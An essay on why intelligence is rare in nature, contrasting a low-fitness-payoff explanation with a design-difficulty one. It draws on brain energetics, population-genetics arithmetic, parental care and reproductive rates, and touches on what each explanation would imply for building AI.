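# Why intelligence is rare in nature: low fitness payoff or difficulty of design, and what each would mean for AI

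## The rarity to be explained and the two explanations

Most animals survive with small brains. A minority, including apes, crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses, learn quickly, solve unfamiliar problems and occasionally invent something. Only *Homo sapiens* has language, open-ended reasoning and technology that builds on itself from one generation to the next. Biologists have two main explanations for why intelligence is so rare. One is that it seldom increases fitness overall, because a big brain needs a lot of energy and a long time to grow, which leaves an animal with fewer resources for offspring. The other is that few arrangements of nerve cells produce intelligence, and evolution, which can only alter what already exists, rarely reaches one of them. The difference matters to engineers trying to build an intelligent machine, because a machine doesn't have to divide its resources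 between a brain and offspring, but a shortage of workable designs could slow anyone searching for one.

Few people have studied why intelligence is rare. Parker and Gibson (1990), in *Why big brains are so rare*, suggested that this neglect comes from a long-standing reluctance to see intelligence as a product of natural selection. Charles Darwin thought selection had produced it, while Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, thought God had. Hardly any biologists now agree with Wallace, but some treat humans' higher mental abilities as a by-product of other adaptations, and others avoid the subject by calling intelligence a meaningless concept. According to the same chapter, those who do think intelligence is useful tend to exaggerate how widely useful it is, and so its rarity baffles them.

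### What is rare

If intelligence means learning and problem-solving of any kind, it is not rare. In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus lists social learning, generalisation, tool use and the recognition of individuals among the abilities that researchers have found in insects and their relatives. She also notes that every attempt to name a single skill unique to humans, such as tool use, memory for particular events or the use of symbols, has run into problems.

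Flexible animal intelligence, meaning the learning, innovation and problem-solving of apes, crows and the others named above, is a more demanding standard, and several lineages have reached it separately. The ancestors of crows and mammals split about 320 million years ago, and those of cuttlefish (close relatives of the octopus) and vertebrates more than 550 million years ago. The review *Time in mind* nonetheless reports something like a memory for particular past events in both crows and cuttlefish, although the cuttlefish brain is organized in a completely different way and has no hippocampus, the structure vertebrates rely on for such memories.

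Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once. Dornhaus describes it as an exceptional degree of flexibility and abstract thought combined with life in large, highly cooperative societies, which together made language and cumulative culture possible. In a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan about the search for extraterrestrial life, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species may have lived on Earth and that only one became intelligent enough to found a civilisation (Mayr and Sagan, 1996, *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*). Dornhaus estimates the proportion at roughly one in 10 million, based on the species alive today.

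Neither figure should be read as a probability, because closely related species are not independent trials. If the whole planet counts as one trial, then the success rate so far is one out of one, as Dornhaus points out. Mayr's comparison with other traits is more informative. He observed that eyes and bioluminescence, an animal's ability to make its own light, have each originated scores of times. Traits that selection favours and that evolution can readily build tend to appear repeatedly, but high intelligence, in his sense of the word, has not.

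### What brain measurements measure

A crow's behaviour is hard to compare with an octopus's, so researchers often compare brains instead. They usually use three measures, each of which has some validity.

Brain mass, the amount of tissue an animal has to grow and feed, is an imperfect guide to intelligence. *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus* observes that it ranges among mammals from 0.04 g in the Etruscan shrew to 10 kg in the sperm whale, varying far more than their mental abilities do. Larger animals need some of the extra tissue to move more muscle and monitor more skin. Small brains can also support advanced abilities. The brains of crows and parrots weigh between 1 and 25 g and a chimpanzee's about 400 g, yet Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2023), in *Why birds are smart*, judge the abilities of these birds comparable with those of great apes. Mass still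 has some value as a guide, since *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* cites earlier work in which absolute brain size correlated closely with self-control and with a combined score on several cognitive tasks.

Relative brain size compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body weight, usually as a ratio called the encephalization quotient. Humans score 7 to 8, far above every other species, which is a large part of the measure's appeal. Further down, the ranking matches intelligence poorly. The African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, which are more flexible thinkers. *Why big brains?* raises another weakness, which is that the quotient changes when the body changes and the brain does not. A lineage that evolves a smaller body therefore rises in the ranking without gaining any neurons.

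Neuron counts are a more direct measure of a brain's machinery. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant. The brain weighed 4.6 kg, about three times as much as a human one, and held 257 billion neurons against the human 86 billion. But 97.5% of those neurons were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the elephant may need them to control its trunk or process very low-pitched calls. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, held 5.6 billion, about a third of the human 16.3 billion. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues conclude that human cognitive superiority goes with the number of cortical neurons. They may be right, but the group had earlier proposed the combined count for cortex and cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant is far ahead of humans. Caspar,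 Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, add that neuron numbers rise with body mass in birds and mammals, so a high count does not necessarily mean unusual intelligence.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think the whole search for the best brain measure is misguided. They compare it to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders, with or without a correction for the car's weight, best captures how the engine works. They think the problem is worse for brains, because a car's acceleration is at least a physical quantity, whereas intelligence is an abstraction modelled on human abilities. This is a good reason not to treat any brain measurement as a score for intelligence. It is a weaker objection to asking why intelligence is rare, since they accept that the behaviour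 of distantly related animals can be called intelligent, provided one does not assume that similar mental processes lie behind it. Despite these criticisms, brain mass is still a sensible measure of how much energy a brain uses, because brain tissue consumes energy whatever it computes.

### The two explanations

Mayr could think of only two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Either natural selection does not favour it, contrary to what people expect, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

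The low-payoff explanation is a version of Mayr's first reason. It holds that intelligence is rare because it usually lowers fitness more than it raises it, where fitness means the expected contribution of a trait's bearers to later generations through survival and reproduction. Biologists like Dornhaus ordinarily think about any mental skill this way: it evolves when its reproductive benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The drawbacks include the resources needed to build and run the nervous system, the time an animal spends gathering information when it could be eating, and the mistakes it makes before it has learned. Dornhaus compares two bees. A solitary cactus bee that feeds from a single species of cactus can recognise its flowers from birth and makes few errors. A young bumblebee can learn to work almost any flower, but may take quite a while to learn what a flower is. Where the cactus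 is always available, the cactus bee's approach works better, although nothing prevents bees from learning.

According to the design-difficulty explanation, intelligence is rare because workable designs are few or hard to reach, even where they would increase fitness. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) describe two imaginary cases. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to the human level, and evolution succeeds only by extraordinary luck, on perhaps one life-bearing planet in 10^1000. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple, easily found algorithms and a smooth path to the human level, which most planets with life eventually reach.

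The pair leaves out the low-payoff explanation. Designs might be plentiful and the path smooth, and human-level intelligence might still be rare because hardly any animal gains by taking the path. Shulman and Bostrom allow for this elsewhere in the paper, observing that higher energy consumption or slower maturation may outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour, and that a short expected life leaves an animal little time to benefit from learning.

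The two explanations may also apply differently at the two levels of intelligence. In slides on the subject, Shulman treats the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants as relatively easy to evolve from a flatworm-like ancestor, but leaves open whether the further step to the human level is hard.

Biologists often mix the two explanations. Parker and Gibson give two answers to their own question. One is that large brains use a lot of energy, which is a low-payoff explanation. The other is "phylogenetic inertia", the tendency of a lineage to keep the body and brain it inherited, which is nearer to design difficulty. Mayr's second reason, that high intelligence is difficult to acquire, is even less clear. He cites the energy that brains use, and a suggestion that human ancestors had to leave the trees before mothers had their arms free to carry helpless infants whose brains were still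 growing. Both points concern the disadvantages of large brains, or the conditions that make those disadvantages bearable, so neither shows whether a workable design is hard to find.

### A formula that keeps them apart

Population genetics, the mathematics of how inherited variants spread, has a formula that assigns the two explanations to different terms. In a population of N animals, each with two copies of every gene, new variants become established at a rate per generation of about

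2Nμ × P_fix

The first part is the supply of workable variants, which arise at rate μ in each of the population's 2N copies of the genome. The second part, P_fix, is the chance that a new variant spreads from the single animal in which it appeared to the whole population. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) traces the history of such models, which became common only after 1969, although their ingredients were decades older. One ingredient is J. B. S. Haldane's 1927 result that P_fix is about 2s for a variant with a small advantage s. If s is 0.01, each copy of the variant leaves on average 1% more copies than its rival does.

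The factor of 2s comes from the risk of early bad luck, and the teaching notes *Probabilities of fixation* derive it in a few lines. A new variant starts as one copy, which leaves a random number of copies, 1 + s on average. Its line dies out only if the lines of all those copies die out. Writing p for the chance that the line survives, and letting the number of copies follow a Poisson distribution (the usual one for rare, independent events), this gives

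1 − p = e^(−(1+s)p)

For small s, the nonzero solution is approximately p = 2s, so about 98 in every 100 new variants with a 1% advantage still disappear.

When s is zero or negative, a more general expression applies, which McCandlish and Stoltzfus quote from a 1938 paper by Sewall Wright. In the same symbols, the rate is 4Nμs / (1 − e^(−4Ns)). For a clear advantage in a large population, this reduces to 4Nμs, the same as 2Nμ × 2s. As s approaches zero, it approaches μ. With N = 10,000, the results are as follows.

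| μ | s | A workable variant arises every | Expected wait until one spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.01 | 50 generations | 2,500 generations |
| 10^-12 | 0.01 | 50 million generations | 2.5 billion generations |
| 10^-6 | 0 | 50 generations | 1 million generations |
| 10^-6 | −0.0001 | 50 generations | about 13 million generations |
| 10^-6 | −0.01 | 50 generations | about 10^177 generations |

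If intelligence is hard to design, μ is tiny. With μ at 10^-12, the variant would do well if it appeared, but it hardly ever appears. Even a species that breeds every year would expect to wait 2.5 billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. If intelligence has a low payoff, s is zero or negative. With μ at 10^-6 and a disadvantage of 1%, a workable variant appears every 50 generations and dies out every time. After a hundred million generations, a biologist would most likely find no trace of the trait in either population, and could not tell from its absence which explanation was correct.

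A change in circumstances, such as a new food source that makes intelligence more valuable, would affect the two histories differently. If designs are scarce, doubling the advantage from 1% to 2% only cuts the wait from 2.5 billion generations to 1.25 billion. But if the variant was common and lowered fitness, turning a 1% loss into a 1% gain cuts the wait from effectively forever to 2,500 generations.

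This arithmetic is crude. It assumes that one mutation can supply intelligence, whereas any real increase must involve many. It also assumes that the effect of each mutation does not depend on the others. The design-difficulty explanation comes close to denying this, since it holds that a change may be useful only after several others that are harmful by themselves, which leaves a fitness valley to cross. McCandlish and Stoltzfus stress that models of this form describe populations that have to wait for new mutations, and that nobody knows how well they fit evolution in nature, where selection can also act on existing variation. Finally, μ has to cover every workable route to intelligence, not just the one that human ancestors took. Sagan made this point against Mayr, arguing that the combined probability of all the routes could be substantial even if each one is unlikely.

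A low fitness payoff can also add to the difficulty of evolving intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that when selection for intelligence is weak, improvements spread slowly, and later improvements that depend on them get fewer chances to arise. In a lineage where the early steps do not increase fitness, the variants needed for the later steps will hardly ever appear, so a low s in the early steps appears as a small μ in the later ones.

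## The energy a larger brain takes to grow and run

The low-payoff explanation requires intelligence to have a drawback for nearly every animal, whatever the animal used it for, and the best candidate is the energy it takes. A nerve cell keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and lets some in when it receives or sends a signal. Pumps in the membrane then push them back out, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three ions. *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing* reports that most of the brain's energy goes to this electrical signalling, above all at synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to the next. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how much energy a brain uses. *From fossils to mind* reports that the human cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but uses only about 10% of its energy, while the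 cerebral cortex has about 20% of the neurons and uses nearly 60%.

### The brain's share of the budget

*Brains and guts in human evolution* (Aiello, 1997) gives figures for a 65-kg man whose body uses 90.6 watts at rest.

| Tissue | Mass (kg) | Watts per kg | Total watts | Share of resting energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1.3 | 11.2 | 14.6 | 16% |
| Heart | 0.3 | 32.3 | 9.7 | 11% |
| Kidneys | 0.3 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 8% |
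| Liver | 1.4 | 12.2 | 17.1 | 19% |
| Gut | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15% |
| Skeletal muscle | 27.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 15% |

Other estimates put the brain's share of resting energy use nearer 20%, though the brain makes up about 2% of body mass. A kilogram of brain thus uses roughly ten times as much energy as an average kilogram of the resting body. The heart and kidneys use more per kilogram, and the liver uses about as much. Gram for gram, human brain tissue doesn't use especially much energy compared with other animals' brain tissue. *Brain and body oxygen requirements of Gnathonemus petersii* (Nilsson, 1996) compares measurements in which a gram of rat brain uses more than twice as much oxygen as a gram of human brain.

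Humans have unusually large brains for the amount of energy their bodies use. In most vertebrates the brain uses 2 to 8% of the oxygen the resting body consumes, and in some other primates it uses 11 to 13%. In crows, mice and several other small birds and mammals, the brain makes up 2.6 to 3.7% of body mass, a larger fraction than in humans. But it uses only 4 to 8% of the resting body's oxygen, because small warm-blooded animals use so much energy for their size.

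The brain's demand for energy is also nearly constant. A hungry animal can save energy by moving less, because resting muscles use little, but its brain's consumption changes little from one activity to another, and the brain may suffer permanent damage if the supply falls (Isler and van Schaik 2014, *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*). The animal must be able to feed its brain through the worst weeks of the year, so a diet that is rich on average may still be inadequate. Consistent with this, Isler, van Schaik and their co-workers found that within each of three groups (lemurs and their relatives, Old World primates, and New World primates), species whose diet varied more in energy content over the year had smaller brains for their body size.

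### Whether a smaller gut pays for a larger brain

The human brain is about 1 kg heavier than that of an average mammal of the same body mass, and it uses 14.6 watts, compared with 3.0 for the average mammal's. Yet human basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at rest, seemed typical for a mammal that size. In 1995 Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a smaller gut had offset the brain's extra energy use. The brain, heart, kidneys, liver and gut together make up about 7% of human body mass but account for nearly 70% of resting energy use. Compared with a typical primate of human size, people have about 850 g more brain and 781 g less gut. At the watts per kilogram in the table, the extra brain tissue uses about 9.5 watts, almost exactly what the smaller gut saves.

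Aiello argues that no organ other than the gut could have shrunk enough to save the energy a larger brain needs. The heart has to be large enough to pump blood around the body, the kidneys have to concentrate urine, and the liver stores the glucose the brain depends on. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that 19 kg of it, 70% of the total, would have to be replaced with tissue that used none. But the gut can shrink if the diet improves, because fruit, oily seeds and meat are easier to digest than leaves. On this view, better food allowed a larger brain to evolve, whether or not the brain was useful because that food was hard to find. Aiello and Wheeler also found that among 18 primate species, those with relatively large guts tended to have relatively small brains (a correlation of −0.69).

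A much larger sample did not support this. *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler, 2011) compared brain and organ masses in 100 mammal species, 23 of them primates. It corrected for fat-free body mass, since a fat animal's organs would otherwise look small for its size. Brain size did not fall as gut size rose, nor did it trade off against the other organs that use a lot of energy. Larger brains did go with smaller fat reserves, especially in wild females. Isler and van Schaik suggest that most mammals survive lean periods either by storing fat or by being clever enough to find food, and that few do both because fat is heavy to carry. They add that the link with fat was a side result and needs to be confirmed in an independent sample.

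Aiello welcomed the new data and told Live Science, in *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, that the answer might combine a smaller gut with more body fat, a different way of moving and other factors. That is reasonable, because a rule can fail across mammals and still describe what happened in one lineage. Isler and van Schaik likewise allow that a gut trade-off may explain the difference between humans and great apes. But human ancestors may have fuelled part of their larger brains simply by using more energy, which would leave less for the hypothesis to explain. The chimpanzee metabolic rates available for comparison came from 27 animals, most of them infants under three. When Isler and van Schaik recalculated them for the same mass of fat-free tissue, chimpanzees used about 1,080 to 1,250 kcal a day at rest and human foragers 1,230 to 1,500.

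The expensive brain hypothesis holds that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or uses less on growth, reproduction or other functions. Different lineages may save energy in different ways. Birds with large brains tend to have small flight muscles, and *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* reports that bigger brains are associated with smaller guts in Lake Tanganyika's cichlid fishes. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute by testing for any one trade-off, because the animal may be saving energy elsewhere. But it does predict that large brains will be rare where energy is scarce or unreliable.

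### Electric fishes

The mormyrids, a family of more than 200 African freshwater fishes, use weak electric discharges to find prey and communicate, and some have brains that are very large for their body size. In the elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, Nilsson found that the brain makes up 3.1% of body mass and estimated that it uses about 60% of the resting animal's oxygen, three times the human share. The estimate is based on brain slices from four fish. Nilsson doubled the slices' oxygen use because slices from mammals use only about half as much oxygen as an intact brain. Without the doubling, the share would still be about 30%.

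The share is so high because the brain is very large for the fish's body and because the fish is cold-blooded. At the same size and temperature, a cold-blooded vertebrate's body uses about a thirteenth as much energy as a warm-blooded one's, but its brain tissue uses nearly as much as a warm-blooded animal's brain tissue. A large brain therefore takes up a much larger share of a fish's energy than of a mammal's.

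Sukhum, Freiler and colleagues (2016), in *The costs of a big brain*, used the family to test how animals meet the energy needs of a larger brain. They compared brain size with resting oxygen consumption, tolerance of low oxygen and the size of other organs in 30 species (the number given in Washington University in St. Louis' *Why big brains are rare*). The fishes with larger brains consumed more oxygen and tolerated low oxygen less well, and there was little sign that their other organs had shrunk. Their need for oxygen may confine the largest-brained species to big, fast-flowing rivers, whereas their smaller-brained relatives can also live in stagnant swamps. Sukhum and colleagues suggest that animals can support a moderate increase in brain size by using less energy elsewhere in the body, but that an extreme increase requires more energy overall.

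Nilsson's fish coped well with low oxygen. They kept up a steady oxygen uptake until the water was down to about 10% of saturation, and gulped at the surface when it fell further. The two findings are compatible because Sukhum and colleagues compared mormyrids with one another. A big-brained species may have evolved efficient breathing and still do worse in low oxygen than its smaller-brained relatives.

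The cerebellum has grown more than any other part of the mormyrid brain, probably in connection with the electric sense, so these fish are better evidence of how much energy brain tissue uses than of how much energy intelligence requires. Mormyrids, which make up about a tenth of Africa's freshwater fish species, also show that an animal can sustain a brain that uses a great deal of energy if the brain does something valuable enough.

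### Why growing animals bear the heaviest cost

Unlike an adult, a young animal has to build its brain, run it and feed the rest of its growing body before the brain is much help in finding food. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, call this the bootstrapping problem.

A large brain needs a lot of energy early in life. Mammals finish growing their brains around the time they stop suckling, well before the body reaches full size, so a juvenile's brain is large for the body that must support it. A developing brain also uses more energy per gram than a mature one, because it forms many synapses and then removes some of them. At the age when children form synapses fastest, the brain accounts for more than 60% of the body's resting energy use. Birds and mammals also need play for their brains to develop properly,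 and play uses still more energy.

The benefits come later, since a brain works poorly until it has matured and had practice. Many young mammals can recognise good food and handle it in simple ways by about weaning, but they learn to extract hidden food or use tools much later. Meanwhile they are small, inexperienced and subordinate to adults, which makes them more likely to starve or meet a predator. Growing faster would shorten this period, but the body can't grow with energy that the brain uses. If a young animal with a large developing brain had to feed itself, it would use more energy than it took in for most of its youth.

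A young animal can meet the energy needs of a large, growing brain if its parents help. Van Schaik and colleagues' definition of parental provisioning includes egg yolk, nourishment in the womb, milk, food brought to the young, and help such as carrying them or keeping them warm. In many vertebrates, brain growth slows sharply at about the age when this support ends. Most fishes, amphibians and reptiles provide little beyond the egg, so their young would need unrealistically long childhoods to grow a mammal-sized brain on food they caught themselves.

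### Newborn size and body temperature

If parents have to supply the energy a young brain needs, species with larger newborns should have larger brains as adults. In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) tested this on 2,580 species, about three-quarters of them birds or mammals. A typical bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as a cold-blooded vertebrate of the same size has. Warm blood cannot be the whole reason, because sharks, rays and other cartilaginous fishes, which are mostly cold-blooded, have relative brain sizes similar to those of birds whose chicks feed themselves from hatching.

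Song and colleagues sorted species by whether the parents abandon their eggs, guard them, carry them or nourish the embryos. Species that provide more care had larger newborns in cartilaginous fishes, amphibians and ray-finned fishes (which include salmon and most other familiar fish), but not in reptiles. They then compared newborn size with adult brain size, correcting for adult body size and shared ancestry. The two were unrelated among species that abandon their eggs in all four cold-blooded classes they examined. Larger newborns went with larger adult brains in ray-finned fishes that carry their eggs, in reptiles and amphibians that guard them, in cartilaginous fishes that nourish their embryos, and in birds and mammals. When they pooled all the species in each class, the relationship was clear only in cartilaginous fishes, birds and mammals.

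Temperature was the second factor. When a cold-blooded animal cools, its brain's energy use falls less than its body's, so the brain takes a larger share of the total. Brains also work less well when they are cold or their temperature fluctuates. In a separate sample of 1,059 species, higher body temperature and larger newborns were both associated with larger brains, and each strengthened the other's effect. The standardised coefficients were 0.23 for newborn mass, 0.19 for temperature and 0.11 for their interaction. The coefficient for newborn mass is therefore about 0.34 in an animal one standard deviation warmer than average and 0.12 in one that is one standard deviation colder. The weaker effect in colder animals may be why coelacanths and hagfishes have small brains despite their remarkably large young.

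The temperature result is less secure within classes, where it pointed the same way in every class but was statistically significant only in cartilaginous fishes, birds and mammals. The Max Planck Society's public summary, *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025), overstates this by describing a significant influence in all vertebrate groups. For fishes, the researchers had to substitute typical water temperature for body temperature, although some sharks can be up to 20 °C warmer than the surrounding water. They expect better measurements would strengthen the link. Temperature cannot help explain why humans have larger brains than other primates, since humans are no warmer, though their newborns are larger.

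Song and colleagues also tested whether warmth mattered only because warm animals have higher metabolic rates. They used path analysis, which ranks diagrams of possible causes by how well they fit the data. Of ten diagrams, the best for 177 bird species and for 240 mammal species had direct arrows to brain size from body temperature and newborn size, but none from basal metabolic rate. Isler and van Schaik had earlier found that metabolic rate could account for up to 35% of the variation in relative brain size among primates, but Song and colleagues note that such studies did not control for body temperature.

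There were too few data to repeat the test in cold-blooded animals, where the answer may differ. *Life in the unthinking depths*, a study of marine bony fishes, separated the effects of temperature and metabolic rate and found a robust link between metabolic rate and brain size. Sukhum and colleagues found a similar link in electric fishes. Energy may still matter in birds and mammals despite the absence of a direct effect, because basal metabolic rate measures what an adult uses at rest, which can be a poor guide to how much food its parents once gave it.

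Song and colleagues doubt that the small-brained classes simply have less use for intelligence, because the social and ecological challenges that might reward a larger brain overlap between warm- and cold-blooded animals. Some fishes live in complicated societies or have demanding diets, yet birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives still have much larger brains for their size. This is a strong argument against explaining the gap by how hard the animals' lives are. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a given amount of extra brain could help a fish less than a mammal even if both faced the same problem. The researchers partly allow for this in their own explanation, in which a cold brain works less well and also takes a larger share of the animal's energy.

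They also doubt that warm blood evolved for the sake of the brain. It may have first let birds sustain flight and early mammals stay active at night, and only later made it possible to fuel large brains. On this account, many lineages have small brains because they never evolved warm blood, which has nothing to do with how nerve cells are arranged. Large brains would then depend on a rare evolutionary event, which doesn't imply that workable brain designs are rare.

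### What correlations across species leave open

These comparisons cannot show what caused what. Producing large newborns may allow a species to evolve a large brain, but a parent with a large brain may also find more food and so produce larger young. Diet and lifespan raise the same problem. Isler and van Schaik accounted for 79% of the variation in relative brain size among non-human primates with three variables: maximum lifespan, the stability of the diet over the year and newborn mass. They warn that a long life may be a result of being clever, or may give an animal enough time to benefit from being clever. For this reason they judged path analysis unsuitable for traits that evolve together. Van Schaik and others later used it in the 2025 study, but they acknowledged the difficulty and checked the result with a model that doesn't assume a direction.

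An earlier case shows the risk of inferring a cause from a correlation. Robert Martin noticed that brain size and basal metabolic rate increase with body size at the same rate across placental mammals, and inferred that the mother's metabolism limits her offspring's brain. But a large study of mammals found that a mother's metabolic rate did not predict the size of her newborn's brain, though the study has drawn a rebuttal. In *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, Martin and Isler caution that establishing a cause takes several tests that rule out other links between the variables.

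A pattern between species may also be absent within them. In *Intraspecific Energetic Trade-Offs and Costs of Encephalization Vary from Interspecific Relationships*, Carlson, Sukhum and Freiler (2018) compared individuals within three species of the electric fishes. The energy demands and trade-offs did not match those they had found across the family. Extra brain tissue still needs energy, but each species may have evolved its own way of supplying it. And a large number of species does not guarantee many independent tests. Birds and mammals make up most of the 2,580 species in the newborn sample, but each group inherited warm blood from its own common ancestor, so the gap between them and cold-blooded vertebrates reflects only a few evolutionary events.

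Even with these weaknesses, the evidence bears on which of the two explanations is right. If variants that enlarge the brain hardly ever arose, there would be little reason to expect brain size to track food supply, warmth and parental care as closely as it does. The pattern suggests that such variants are common enough and that they spread where animals can meet the extra energy demand. It is much weaker evidence about whether a larger brain will be organised in a way that produces intelligence, so a shortage of designs could still matter there. Watts and oxygen use also don't measure fitness. The extra energy a larger brain needs makes intelligence a net disadvantage only if it leads to enough deaths or lost births to outweigh the larger brain's benefits.

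## Slow reproduction and the grey ceiling on brain size

A wild Sumatran orangutan has her first infant at about 14 and the next seven or eight years later, according to *Reproductive parameters of wild and captive great apes*, a table from a chapter by the anthropologist Melissa Emery Thompson. The age at first birth is based on only five females. Mammals with large brains tend to start breeding late and to breed rarely, and orangutans are an extreme case. Having fewer births reduces fitness directly, unlike using more energy.

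### Later births, fewer births and longer lives

A larger brain takes longer to grow, both before and after birth. Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, compared up to 128 species of placental mammal. They found that species born with large brains have long pregnancies but do not suckle for unusually long. Species whose brains grow a lot after birth suckle for a long time but do not have unusually long pregnancies. If large-brained animals simply did everything slowly, both groups should have long pregnancies and long suckling. The pattern suggests that the extra time is needed to grow the brain.

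A mother who spends longer on each infant has fewer infants. *The Expensive Brain* (Isler and van Schaik, 2009) reports that large-brained mammals have fewer young per year than their smaller-brained relatives. Large-brained species that bear one well-developed infant at a time take longer to mature, while those that bear litters of helpless young have smaller litters instead.

Large-brained mammals also live longer, which gives them more years to breed. González-Lagos, Sol and Reader (2010) found this in *Large-brained mammals live longer*, a study of 493 species, and the pattern held when they subtracted the years before the first birth. They suggest that flexible animals cope better with unfamiliar dangers and shortages. But relative brain size accounted for only about 13% of the variation in lifespan after they allowed for body size, and they conclude that a longer breeding life only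 partly makes up for the delay in first birth.

Some animals would not live much longer if they were cleverer, because predators kill most adults whatever the adults do. Isler and van Schaik think this is why tree squirrels and ground squirrels differ in relative brain size, since their lives differ mainly in the risk of being eaten.

*Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) cites figures comparing these changes across primates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely species differ from the average. A species whose relative brain size is one standard deviation larger has its first birth 0.6 standard deviations later and a yearly birth rate 0.5 lower, but its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 longer. The gain in lifespan looks too small to compensate. However, the figures can't simply be added, because a standard deviation of lifespan and a standard deviation of birth rate may not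 affect population growth equally.

### Cole's equation

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole published an equation that combines the three quantities to give a population's maximum yearly growth rate, r_max. This is the rate under ideal conditions, which Cole took to mean that no female dies before her last birth.

Suppose that a population grows at a steady rate r, and that every female has b daughters a year from age α to age ω. If B daughters are born this year, then B·e^(-rx) were born x years ago, because the population was smaller then. Those females are now aged x, and each has b daughters this year. Adding up the daughters of mothers of every breeding age must give B, and dividing through by B leaves

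1 = b·e^(-rα) + b·e^(-r(α+1)) + … + b·e^(-rω)

Each term is e^(-r) times the one before. Multiplying both sides by 1 − e^(-r) therefore cancels everything on the right except the beginning and the end, and rearranging gives Cole's equation:

1 = e^(-r) + b·e^(-rα) − b·e^(-r(ω+1))

Setting r to zero always satisfies this, so r_max is the other solution, which a computer can find by trial and error.

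Two imaginary apes reproduce at different rates. The faster one first gives birth at 14, has an infant every five and a half years and last gives birth at 45. Half of the infants are daughters, so b is 1/11. The slower one has a larger brain and gives birth every eight years from age 16 until she is 50, so b is 1/16. The table shows how r_max changes as the faster ape's figures are replaced with the slower ape's, one at a time.

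| | First birth (α) | Daughters per year (b) | Last birth (ω) | r_max | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster ape | 14 | 1/11 | 45 | 0.038 | 18 |
| Later first birth only | 16 | 1/11 | 45 | 0.034 | 20 |
| Fewer births only | 14 | 1/16 | 45 | 0.024 | 28 |
| Later and fewer births | 16 | 1/16 | 45 | 0.021 | 33 |
| Slower ape | 16 | 1/16 | 50 | 0.025 | 28 |
| Slower ape that breeds forever | 16 | 1/16 | none | 0.036 | 19 |

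The slower ape has 35 breeding years, three more than the faster one, but her population grows about a third more slowly, mostly because of her lower birth rate. Five more years of breeding would raise r_max only from 0.021 to 0.025. Even if she never died and never stopped breeding, her population would still grow more slowly than the faster ape's.

A longer life helps so little because late births contribute less to growth than early ones. By the time a mother is 45, a daughter she had at 14 has been breeding for years and may have granddaughters. In a population growing at 0.038 a year, a daughter born when her mother is 45 adds about 30% as much to growth as one born when her mother is 14.

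### The ceiling

Isler and Van Schaik (2009), in *Why are there so few smart mammals (but so many smart birds)?*, found the same pattern in real species. Species with larger brains have a lower maximum rate of population growth (r_max), because their longer lifespans do not fully make up for slower growth and reproduction. Ecologists already knew that populations of large animals grow slowly. Isler and Van Schaik attribute this to brain size, at least in warm-blooded vertebrates, because they found that the link between brain mass and r_max was not a side effect of body size.

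The grey ceiling hypothesis holds that every lineage has a brain size above which it reproduces too slowly to avoid a high risk of extinction. Any species can lose half its population to disease or drought. After such a loss, the faster-breeding ape would need at least 18 years to recover its numbers and the slower-breeding ape at least 28. Real recoveries take longer because some animals always die young, and another disaster may strike before the population has recovered.

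Slow breeders also adapt slowly. Isler and van Schaik point out in their later review that a population near the ceiling cannot respond genetically to a rapid change in its surroundings, and they regard this as a threat even to orangutans, which seldom die young. Natural selection depends on some animals leaving more offspring than others, and a species with few offspring has little room for such differences. If every female lived through all her breeding years, the faster ape would have 2.9 daughters and the slower ape 2.2. The faster ape's population could then lose nearly two-thirds of each generation's daughters before they bred and still hold steady, while the slower ape's could lose just over half.

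The ceiling is an inference from living species, and nobody has watched a lineage die out by crossing it. Isler and Van Schaik predicted from it that brain size should help to explain which groups of animals go extinct. But large-brained species may have fewer population crashes to recover from, which would make a low r_max less dangerous for them. Song and van Schaik cite studies in which the populations of larger-brained primates and birds were more stable.

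### Help with feeding the young

The steep fall in r_max was absent in species where the father or other animals help the mother feed the young. Biologists call such help allomaternal care. In cooperative breeding, relatives or other group members regularly help look after and feed the young. A mother with such help can start her next infant sooner because she no longer has to provide all the food herself. According to *The Expensive Brain*, some cooperatively breeding carnivores reproduce faster than related species despite having large brains.

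Isler and Van Schaik use help with feeding to explain why large brains have evolved independently far more often in birds than in mammals. In most bird species with helpless chicks, including crows and parrots, both parents bring food. A female mammal produces all the milk and usually gets no help from the father. If help with feeding removes the ceiling, many bird lineages never faced the limit that applied to most mammal lineages.

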